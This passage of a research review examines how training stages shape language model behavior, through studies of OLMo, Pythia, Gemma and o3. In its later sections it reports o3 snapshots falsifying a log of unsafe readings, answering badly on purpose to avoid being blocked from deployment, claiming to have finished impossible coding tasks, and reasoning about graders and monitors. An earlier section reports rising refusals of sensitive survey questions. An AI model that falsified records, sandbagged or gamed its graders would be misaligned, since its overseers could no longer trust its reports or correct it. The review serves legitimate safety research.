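OLMo 3.1 32B scored −11.5 percentage points after SFT and +9.8 after DPO. The negative score means that the SFT checkpoint claimed an injection more often when there was none than when there was one. One possible reason is that the researchers' judge had to count incoherent replies as "no". A strong injection can garble a reply, which would lower the number of "yes" answers on real injections for a model that otherwise tends to say yes. Both the base model and the SFT checkpoint often reported injections that had not happened. After DPO these false alarms fell to about zero, while the model still reported some real injections.

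DPO follows SFT in this lineage, so the difference could come from the method, the data, or further training of any kind. To separate these possibilities, the researchers trained LoRA adapters on the SFT checkpoint with 5,000 preference pairs, changing one factor at a time.

| Model or training run | Score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ai2's SFT checkpoint, no further training | −11.5 |
| Ai2's DPO checkpoint | +9.8 |
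| DPO on the SFT checkpoint | +14.4 |
| DPO without the comparison to the starting model | +12.8 |
| DPO on the base model, skipping SFT | +8.4 |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |
| SFT on the preferred answers only | −13.5 |
| SFT on the rejected answers only | −16.2 |

The ability appeared only when training taught the model to favor the preferred answers over the rejected ones. Training the model to imitate the preferred answers did not produce it. The subject of the pairs mattered much less. Scores stayed between +8.3 and +14.2 when any one subject area was removed, and ranged from +3.8 to +14.9 when the model was trained on a single area. These results are much better evidence for the role of DPO than the two official checkpoints alone, although the researchers did not work out why learning from preferences has this effect.

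The ability is also modest. After Ai2's DPO, the model both reported the injection and named the word in 3.5% of trials, up from 1.7% after SFT. Results for Google's Gemma 3 27B suggest that much of the change is in how readily the model reports an injection. Its base model reported one in about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one. The finished assistant reported about 39% of real injections of the same strength and gave no false alarms. At a lower strength, the assistant detected only 10.8%. Removing the direction in its activations that drives refusals raised this to 63.8%, with a false alarm rate of 7.3%. Post-training had therefore taught the model both to distinguish trials with an injection from those without and to deny having noticed anything.

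### Harmful role-play and the data behind it

DPO can also make a model less safe, and with open data it's possible to look for the pairs that did it. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, searched for behaviors that DPO had introduced without deciding beforehand what they were looking for. For a user's prompt p, to which the SFT checkpoint replies r₀ and the DPO checkpoint replies r₁, they calculated

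v(p) = ā(p, r₁) − ā(p, r₀),

where ā is the average activation over the tokens of the reply. For each preference pair d in the training data, they made the same subtraction with its preferred and rejected answers:

v(d) = ā(prompt, preferred) − ā(prompt, rejected).

Xiao and Aranguri measured all of these activations in the SFT checkpoint, so the vectors are comparable. A high cosine similarity between v(p) and v(d) means that training on the pair d should push the model in the direction in which its reply to p changed. They calculated this similarity for a random sample of real user prompts and a random sample of training pairs, grouped the prompts and pairs with similar patterns, and read the groups.

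One group of prompts that Xiao and Aranguri tested on OLMo 3 7B consisted of role-play requests for harmful content. They ran each prompt 50 times on both checkpoints, and the share of harmful replies rose from 39.3% after SFT to 70.0% after DPO. They describe the model as susceptible only after DPO, but at 39.3% it was already quite susceptible before. Because they found these prompts by looking for changes, the figures don't estimate how often the model complies with harmful role-play in general.

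For OLMo 3, the link to particular training pairs is based only on vector similarity, because Xiao and Aranguri did not retrain that model. They used OLMo 2 7B and a different behavior to test whether the method finds the responsible data. After SFT, this model almost always refused harmful requests that came with a harmless formatting instruction, but after DPO it sometimes complied. They averaged v(p) over 150 prompts that showed this behavior, ranked all 378,341 preference pairs against the average, and repeated the whole DPO stage after either removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs or swapping the two answers in each.

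| Pairs that they changed | Harmful replies after removal | Harmful replies after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original recipe) | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| 30,000 random pairs | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| 30,000 pairs ranked by activations | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| 30,000 pairs ranked by a language model's toxicity scores | 3.6% | 3.7% |

In many of the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Ai2 had sampled answers from 20 language models and used GPT-4o to grade them, so a compliant answer was preferred whenever it got the higher grade. Removing these pairs left arithmetic and instruction-following scores unchanged. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in these pairs lowered arithmetic accuracy from 72.5% to 68.2%, but doing so in random pairs lowered it by about as much.

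Ranking by activations works best for large removals. With only 3,000 pairs removed, ranking by toxicity led to fewer harmful replies (3.5% against 5.1%). Removing random pairs gave rates from 6.7% to 8.2%, depending on the number removed, so differences of about a point may reflect only variation between training runs.

Xiao and Aranguri also tried to trace the behavior to particular source models. They removed every pair with an answer from the four models their ranking flagged most often, which cut harmful replies to 2.3%. But those four models wrote the preferred answer in 99,004 pairs, more than a quarter of the data, and they did not run a comparison that removed four other models at random. Other rankings picked partly different sets of four, and removing any one of these sets lowered the rate to between 1.2% and 3.3%. This suggests that many of the 20 models contributed answers of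 this kind.

### Refusing questions about values

Post-training can also make a model refuse more. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models how people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa would answer 864 questions from two public opinion surveys. They classed 29 questions as sensitive, on subjects such as gender equality and religious tolerance. On these, OLMo 3 32B refused 9.3% of the time after SFT, 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after RL.

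With only 29 sensitive questions, the whole increase is equivalent to the model newly refusing about eight of them everywhere. Elsewhere, Zahraei and colleagues give the same 35.7% as the model's rate when an English prompt asks it to imagine being a citizen of the country, so the increase may apply more to that wording than to the others.

They argue that post-training blocks the model from using knowledge it still has. They measured accuracy by how close the model's answer came to the survey average, with 1 for an exact match. The 32B model's accuracy on the sensitive questions it answered was 0.599 after SFT, 0.670 after DPO and 0.667 after RL. This alone is weak evidence, because the model answered different questions at each stage and could have started refusing the ones it would get wrong.

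Zahraei and colleagues also read the probabilities of the answer options at the moment of refusal. Across all models, these hidden answers scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave freely. The difference is small, and the hidden answers to individual questions change when the options are relabeled, so they use only the averages. For more direct evidence, they removed the refusal direction from the models' activations, and the models then gave the answers that the probabilities had indicated.

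They also conclude that the training recipe, not the model's size, determines how much more often a model refuses sensitive questions than harmless ones. This gap grows through SFT, DPO and RL within the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families, which shows that post-training matters. The evidence against an effect of size is weak. The correlation between size and the gap was 0.17 across 17 models, but with so few models the 95% interval runs from about −0.34 to 0.60, so size could still have a substantial effect.

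### Misalignment during narrow fine-tuning

Researchers can also make their own checkpoints by fine-tuning a released model and saving it every few steps. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, did this to find out when emergent misalignment begins. They trained 12 open models, from 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and a second copy of each on secure code. Each run had about 40 steps. They had the models complete 240 neutral sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and power, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. A model counted as misaligned if the insecure copy scored significantly worse than the secure one.

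Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both random seeds that Schreiber and Goldstein tried. Three other models became misaligned with one seed, and the rest with neither. For each run that ended in misalignment, the table gives the last checkpoint at which the two copies did not differ significantly and how much of the insecure-coding skill the model had learned by then.

| Model | Seed | Last checkpoint before misalignment | Skill learned by then |
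|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | First | Step 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | Second | Step 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | First | Step 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | Second | Step 12 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 base (671B) | Second | Step 36 | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Second | Step 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B base | Second | Step 32 | 100% |

In most runs, the models had nearly mastered the task before they became misaligned, so stopping early would have kept most of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein infer that misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has learned the task. The timing varies a lot, though. DeepSeek-V3.1 can train on about 1,000 examples in eight steps, and for Qwen3-235B the safe period was twice as long with one seed as with the other. A developer would have to test for misalignment during each run, because a stopping point from an earlier run might come too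 late.

The dates also depend on statistical significance. Llama 3.1 70B ended 0.99 points worse than its secure copy with its first seed, which was not a significant difference, while Qwen3-30B's base model ended a significant 1.00 points worse with its second seed. A small amount of misalignment could therefore be present before the last "safe" checkpoint.

### Why a stage's effect may not carry over to another recipe

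None of these behaviors was an obvious aim of the training that produced it. Ai2's preference pairs were meant to improve answers in general, and Schreiber and Goldstein's examples contained only code. Most of the studies needed a comparison condition to show that a change was specific: trials with no injection, harmless survey questions, or a copy trained on secure code. Heidari and colleagues had no such control for remarks about being tested in their study of evaluation awareness. They scored only replies to benchmark prompts, so they can't tell whether the SFT checkpoints would speculate about tests just as often in ordinary chats.

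DPO trains a model on preference pairs, so its effect depends on which responses the pairs favor. During DPO, OLMo 3 7B became more willing to take part in harmful role-play, while the 32B model became more likely to refuse survey questions. In OLMo 2, changing 8% of the pairs while still using DPO removed most of the harmful compliance. DPO on pairs that consistently favor refusing harmful requests should not produce the increase in harmful compliance that Xiao and Aranguri found.

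"OLMo 3's DPO stage" is ambiguous because the Think and Instruct models have separate preference data. Heidari and colleagues followed the Think model, while the introspection result comes from the Instruct model. The starting checkpoint also matters, since the same DPO method gave a score of +14.4 from the SFT checkpoint and +8.4 from the base model. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 agree on refusals, but their results are less independent than they look because Ai2 developed both recipes.

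The ability to notice an injection is the most likely to carry over. It appeared with preference pairs on any subject and with variants of the DPO rule, and the researchers got a similar effect by training Gemma 3's base model. But the same dataset can have different effects depending on the model or checkpoint. Fine-tuning on insecure code made two of the 12 models consistently misaligned and left seven unaffected, and Wen and colleagues found that the effect of such training also varied between pretraining checkpoints of a single model.

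## From the timing of a change to its cause and to prediction

If a behavior is missing from a base model and present after SFT, something between the two checkpoints produced it, but the timing alone doesn't show what. Developers change several things at once between stages. SFT uses new text, puts it in a chat format and trains the model to predict only the answers. The learning rate also restarts. In OLMo 2 1B it falls to zero over mid-training, so SFT can't continue from that value.

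Any of these changes could explain why a model starts to flatter users after SFT. The examples may contain flattery. The chat format may prompt the model to imitate a polite assistant, which it already learned to do during mid-training. Larger updates may have weakened something that suppressed flattery. Fully separating the effects of the four changes would take 16 runs, one for every combination of old and new settings. Changing one setting at a time takes only five runs, including the original, but misses effects that need two changes together, such as flattery that the model learns from the examples only when they are in chat format.

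Some combinations of objective and data are impossible. DPO needs pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so nobody can run it on ordinary web pages to isolate the objective's effect. The study of models that detect changes to their own activations came close to isolating it by using SFT on the preferred answers alone.

Checkpoints within a stage narrow the possible causes of a change. Between steps 500 and 1,000 of one SFT run, the format and the objective stay the same, so neither can by itself explain a behavior that appears in that interval. The remaining candidates are the particular batches, the amount of training and the changing learning rate.

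### What each comparison can identify

| Comparison | What the two models share | What a difference shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two finished models | The test | That they behave differently | When the difference arose, and why |
| Two checkpoints of one lineage | Architecture, tokenizer and all training up to the earlier checkpoint | The interval in which the behavior changed | Which part of the training in that interval caused it |
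| Two branches of a fork | All training up to the split | That the difference arose after the split | Which of the differences between the branches caused it |
| A run repeated from a checkpoint with one thing altered | Everything except the alteration and its consequences | The effect of that alteration in that run | Whether other seeds, sizes and starting points give the same effect |

A fork made for a product is usually a weak experiment because its branches differ in several ways. OLMo 3 Think and Instruct, for example, differ in SFT examples, preference pairs and RL. If one is more sycophantic than the other, their shared pretraining can't be the reason, but any of those three differences could be.

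The repeated run is the only comparison in the table that isolates one cause, and it requires the most from the developer. The researcher needs the weights, the training code, the exact order of the data and the optimizer state, a set of running averages that the training program keeps for every weight and uses to size each update. EleutherAI had these states for Pythia but did not release them, so an outsider who resumes a Pythia run starts with fresh averages. They should therefore resume the run twice, with and without the alteration, and compare the two copies with each other instead of with the original.

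A control that makes an irrelevant change of the same size also helps. When Xiao and Aranguri repeated OLMo 2's DPO stage, they used this control by removing random pairs instead of the suspected ones in some reruns. Their result shows that the suspected pairs contributed to harmful compliance in that recipe, but a different dataset could teach the same habit in another way.

### Retraining Pythia with feminine pronouns

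The Pythia paper contains an early experiment of this kind, on how the pronouns in the training text affect a model's gender stereotypes. Biderman and colleagues took saved checkpoints of the Pythia models with 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B parameters trained on the deduplicated Pile. They resumed each run 21 billion tokens before its end, which is the last 7% of training or about 10,000 steps. The models trained on the same passages in the same order as before, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. Comparing models trained on two different corpora would have introduced many other differences, and even the order of the data can affect measured bias. For the 1.4B model, they also ran a longer version that covered the last 63 billion tokens, or 21%.

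Both bias tests were adapted from versions written for other kinds of model. WinoBias tests whether a model links pronouns to occupations by stereotype. In the adapted version, the model is given a sentence about two people known only by their occupations, such as a mover who asks a librarian about some books, and asked whether "him" or "her" can replace "the librarian". The score is the share of questions on which the model gives the stereotypical pronoun the higher probability. A score of 1 means the model always follows the stereotype, and 0.5 means no bias. CrowS-Pairs has two versions of each sentence, one more stereotyping than the other. Its score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyping version is more predictable to the model.

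On WinoBias, stereotyped answers became less common at every size. The 6.9B model changed most, crossing 0.5 from favoring the stereotype to favoring its opposite. Bias on CrowS-Pairs also fell at every size, and most in the larger models, which started with more. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, did not drop much. Biderman and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more because they learn correlations in their data more strongly.

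The experiment shows that this edit lowered the measured bias in these runs, which no comparison of finished models could have shown. Why it did so is less clear. The edit raised the number of feminine pronouns and also attached them to people and occupations that had masculine ones. These two changes may have different effects, and the WinoBias score can't fully separate them. If half of the questions concern stereotypically female occupations, a model that always answers "her" scores 0.5 and looks unbiased, so a general preference for "her" could explain a fall toward 0.5. It couldn't explain a fall below 0.5 on such a set. The 6.9B model's score did fall below 0.5, so the links between occupations and pronouns probably changed in that model too.

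The timing of the edit also matters. Pythia's second pass through the deduplicated Pile began near step 99,000, and even the longer retraining didn't begin until near step 113,000, so the models had already trained once on the original version of the edited passages. The edited text also came last, so they had little time to forget it. The results give little evidence about the effect of masculine pronouns early in training, and none about whether the change would survive post-training, which Pythia models don't have.

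The experiment also does not give a reliable size for the effect. CrowS-Pairs scores fluctuated during training, and Biderman and colleagues could not tell whether the model's bias was changing or the test was unreliable. Retraining several copies with different seeds would help answer this.

### Predicting, intervening and designing

Three years later, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argued that such work should be central to AI research. They say developers treat a trained model as a finished object and repair its faults afterward. For example, when the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them. The pictures became more varied, but the model's associations did not change. Biderman and colleagues write that a scientific account would explain why a model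 developed a behavior.

They propose to judge progress toward such an account by three abilities, each harder than the one before:

- Predicting means forecasting a property of a model from its training setup, before the run ends and ideally before it begins.
- Intervening means noticing that a run is heading somewhere undesirable and redirecting it while it continues.
- Designing means choosing the properties first and then building a training procedure that reliably produces them.

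Their example of a good prediction comes from Darwin. In 1862 he saw an orchid whose nectar lay at the bottom of a spur nearly 30 centimeters long and concluded that a moth with a long enough proboscis must exist. Such a moth was found more than four decades later. In AI research, scaling laws similarly forecast a model's final loss from its size and training budget. For intervention, they cite Chen and colleagues (2024), who saw that internal syntactic structure appeared suddenly in language models shortly before a jump in grammatical ability. By changing when the structure formed, Chen and colleagues confirmed that it caused the jump, which they could not have established from the order of the two events alone.

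Developers mostly can't design training to produce a behavior they have chosen in advance. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to draw women in each profession as often as official labor statistics record them there. Using the same proportions in the training pictures doesn't work, because models tend to exaggerate the imbalances in their data, and no known training method produces the intended proportions. Similarly, the pronoun intervention succeeded, but Biderman and colleagues had no way to calculate how many pronouns to replace, and the 6.9B model ended up with the opposite bias.

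The position paper presents memorization as the field that has made the most progress, but two of its claims about it are too strong. It says an earlier study showed that intermediate checkpoints predict memorization better than smaller finished models do, but the corrected figures for Pythia 12B don't support this. It also says later work confirmed that models memorize text seen late in training more, but in the partial rerun of OLMo 2 1B, text from the end of the stage was not memorized more.

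Biderman and colleagues distinguish two ways to ask which training examples caused a behavior. One is about the run that actually happened, with its particular data order, and the other is about the average over many runs with the data reshuffled. An example from the last batch of a run may have a large effect in that run and almost none on average. They complain that researchers often confuse the two questions. A developer who wants to repair a released model needs to know what happened in that model's run, while one choosing data for the next model needs the average effect.

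### Is a theory of training necessary?

Many developers would say they don't need a theory, because large experiments, benchmarks and repairs after training have kept improving models. Biderman and colleagues accept this record but reply that the gains are fragile, since success at one scale gives limited guidance at the next and nobody can foresee the failures. This is a good argument for recording and forecasting more during training, but a weaker one for theory. Their best example of prediction is scaling laws, which are curves fitted to earlier runs, and Biderman and colleagues concede that a fitted curve can predict a property without explaining it. To persuade an engineer, they would need a theory that forecast something about a large new run that no fitted curve had, and their case studies contain few such forecasts.

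Another objection is that neural networks are too complex for theory, or training too random. Proponents answer that thermodynamics and genetics also deal with random processes, and that partial regularities can still guide decisions. This is convincing for averages. Ten Pythia runs with different seeds mostly ended with similar accuracy, much as a gas has a predictable pressure although its molecules move at random. But two of those runs could have the same accuracy and still give different answers to more than a third of the questions. Developers sometimes need to predict a specific behavior, such as whether a model will recite a particular document, and a law about averages may not be enough for that.

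Safety researchers raise the more practical difficulty that people are using these models now, and post-training is the quickest way to make them less harmful. Biderman and colleagues agree that post-training measures are often necessary but blame these measures for recurring failures, such as refusals that disappear when a user puts a harmful question in the past tense or in a language with little training data. Those failures show that safeguards added at the end are brittle, but showing that safeguards built in earlier would hold up better would require testing both under the same attacks.

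Studying training can also produce quick fixes. Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid emergent misalignment in five of the seven runs in which it appeared, without explaining why it arises, by stopping at an earlier checkpoint that kept at least 90% of the coding skill. They report that CAFT, a method based on interpretability, gives a better trade-off between skill and alignment, but it has to be adapted to each model. Finding a simple fix before a theory suits the pragmatists and supports the position paper's claim that each ability is worth having before the theory is complete.

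The newest objection is that AI systems could do the research themselves, and that people need not understand the results as long as the models improve. The position paper replies that this would only speed up work on systems whose failures remain poorly understood. But the paper's three abilities, which are to reliably forecast, correct and design training runs, can't settle the matter, because an automated researcher might have them too.

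### A formula for when induction heads form

The best test of whether training follows a quantitative law concerns the induction head, a small mechanism that forms early. An attention head is a part of a transformer that, at each token, gives weights to earlier tokens and draws information from them. An induction head is an attention head that completes repeated pairs. If a story has mentioned "Marta Petrov" and "Marta" comes up again, the head puts its weight on the token that followed "Marta" the first time, which raises the probability of "Petrov". Researchers have linked induction heads to a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, although later work suggests that other heads account for much of this ability.

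Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tried to predict when induction heads form. They gave each checkpoint a sequence of up to 50 random tokens, repeated once. In the second copy, they measured how much weight each head put on the token that had followed the current token in the first copy. They used random tokens so that word pairs learned in training couldn't help the model. Across checkpoints, this weight stays low, rises steeply and levels off, so they fitted three straight segments to the curve and took the first bend as the onset.

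They trained small models of 50M, 125M and 350M parameters on a billion tokens each, with different batch sizes (the number of passages in one step) and context sizes (the length of each passage in tokens), and added six Pythia models. Across 35 models, the onset followed

U = T / (B^0.37 · C^0.62),

where U is the number of training steps, B the batch size, C the context size and T a constant, e^13.26 or about 574,000. Multiplying both sides by B · C, the number of tokens in a step, gives the onset in tokens:

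N = T · B^0.63 · C^0.38.

If a developer doubles the batch size, the heads form after 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, so the formula puts the onset near step 400, or a little over 0.8 billion tokens, between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. Aoyama and colleagues left out the OLMo models because their first checkpoint after the start probably comes too late to catch the onset.

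Aoyama and colleagues trained six of the settings with three seeds each. The table compares the average onset with the value that their fitted coefficients give.

| Batch size | Context size | Predicted onset (steps) | Observed onset (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,800 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,900 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,350 | 970 |
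| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 810 |

The formula gets the order right and is within about 40% every time. But the errors aren't random. With a batch of 16 and a context of 2,048, the three seeds differed by only about 2%, yet the formula is off by a third. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to these six settings alone, the exponent for batch size was 0.47 instead of 0.37. The real relationship is probably more complicated than a product of two powers.

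The paper emphasizes a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed onsets in tokens. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because both quantities include the number of tokens per step, which varies from about 500 to 2 million. The paper also reports a stricter test, which fits the formula on 28 of the models and predicts the onset in steps for the other seven. Over five splits, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variation. This is good for a formula that uses two settings and nothing about the content of the text.

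They also report that model size makes no difference. The tested sizes run from 50M to 6.9B, a factor of about 140, but every model above 350M is a Pythia model with the same batch and context. The estimated effect of size was close to zero, but its 95% interval still allows size to shift the onset by a factor of almost two across that range. They did not vary the learning rate in their own models, and they expect vocabulary size to matter. The formula may therefore need a new constant for a different training recipe.

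To study the cause, Aoyama and colleagues also trained 60 models on generated text, varying how often a token repeats an earlier one (frequency) and how often the repeat has the same successor as before (reliability). In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, the second A and the second E, have the same successor as before, so the reliability is 0.5. When the frequency was 0.1, the heads formed only if the reliability was 0.3 or more. When the reliability was 0.1, they didn't form at any frequency. Swapping the two values leaves the number of repeated pairs the same but sometimes changes the outcome, so that number can't be the whole explanation.

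By the position paper's standard, this is prediction, since a developer can calculate before the run starts when the event will occur. But the event is an easy case because it comes within roughly the first billion tokens, it has a sharp onset, and every ordinary text contains repeated pairs. An earlier onset isn't always better. When Aoyama and colleagues raised the batch size with the context fixed at 1,024, the final loss improved up to a batch of 64 and then got worse. A disposition such as sycophancy depends on what the text contains, so a developer probably can't predict its onset from two numbers in the training configuration.

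### From open suites to frontier models

Most people use models whose checkpoints only the developer can load. These models differ from those in the open suites in scale and in how much synthetic text and RL their training included. How much each difference matters depends on the finding.

Scale is the easiest to reason about, because the open suites come in several sizes. Induction heads formed at nearly the same point in training across sizes, so this timing may well hold in larger models. The effect of the pronoun edit grew with size, which suggests it would be stronger in a larger model, though not by how much. OLMo 3's test scores swung in the 32B model on tests that the 7B model failed throughout, so a larger model's scores might swing on harder tests or stay steady on all of them.

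Synthetic text is harder to account for. Much of it comes from other language models and may reproduce their tendencies, and Biderman and colleagues consider it an open question whether such text hides or strengthens a bias in the original data. OLMo 3's post-training uses a lot of synthetic text, but its pretraining data is mostly ordinary web pages.

The best evidence on RL comes from a developer's own checkpoints. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined snapshots of o3, a reasoning model it released in 2025, from a portion of RL aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. Over this stretch, the share of replies to alignment tests in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. OpenAI also tracked metagaming, a broader habit in which the model reasons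 about how someone will grade or monitor it, beyond anything in the scenario. Metagaming rose on both kinds of test, and OpenAI saw similar increases in more recent RL runs.

All the snapshots come from one stage, so a new objective or chat format can't explain the rise. Longer reasoning doesn't explain it either, since metagaming also rose in a test where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. The incentive did matter. Reasoning about evaluation increased in a test where the model learns that a high score will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to answer badly on purpose, but not in a version where a low score blocks deployment. However, OpenAI changed the tests, not the training, so the study doesn't identify which RL tasks produced the habit.

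Safety training then had very different effects on different tests:

| Test | Measure | End of capabilities RL | Deployed o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log of unsafe readings | Metagaming | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Falsifying a log of unsafe readings | Misaligned actions | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Answering badly to avoid being blocked | Metagaming | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Answering badly to avoid being blocked | Misaligned actions | 1.7% | 10.8% |
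| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | Metagaming | 62.1% | 58.3% |

Running the log test only on the deployed model would find almost nothing, although the behavior had been common a few stages earlier. The snapshots don't establish what happened to it. OpenAI says the model may have learned to act well for good reasons or may have stopped writing down its reasoning about graders. OpenAI also said, as quoted in a discussion of *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, that more capabilities training after safety training raised reasoning about reward again, though it had not looked into this in depth.

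These results differ from those for OLMo 3, where remarks about being tested rose most during SFT and much less during RL. The two don't contradict each other, because OpenAI's snapshots begin during RL and so can't show what SFT did to o3, and the tests and graders were different. Still, a training stage may affect a closed model differently from an open one. RL's modest effect in OLMo 3 is poor evidence that its effect will also be modest for a developer who runs much more RL on different tasks.

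In a second study of RL at a frontier developer, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (July 2026) asked whether models do what they believe their grader rewards. Most of the team works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the rest at OpenAI. According to Apollo's research page, *Scheming research*, they found that RL in production training increases reward-seeking. This agrees with the rise in metagaming, though neither result is independent of OpenAI.

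Developers also test snapshots of new models before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests on several snapshots with broad safety training, several without safeguards, and the final release candidate. Outside evaluators sometimes get snapshots too. Apollo Research compared GPT-5.6 Sol with pre-release checkpoints and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming. In 2025, Apollo found that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 used strategic deception more than any frontier model it had studied before. That finding may not apply to the released model.

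The developer chooses the few points in a run that these assessments cover, and outsiders can't read the training data used between those points. Apollo Research has called for outside assessments of whole training runs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside the companies, with the same access as senior alignment researchers, and check alignment throughout a model's life. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators. Access has been limited so far. Two outside groups that investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 couldn't query the model involved. With snapshots from every stage, evaluators could run the published tests from the OLMo and Pythia studies on a frontier model and see which results hold there.
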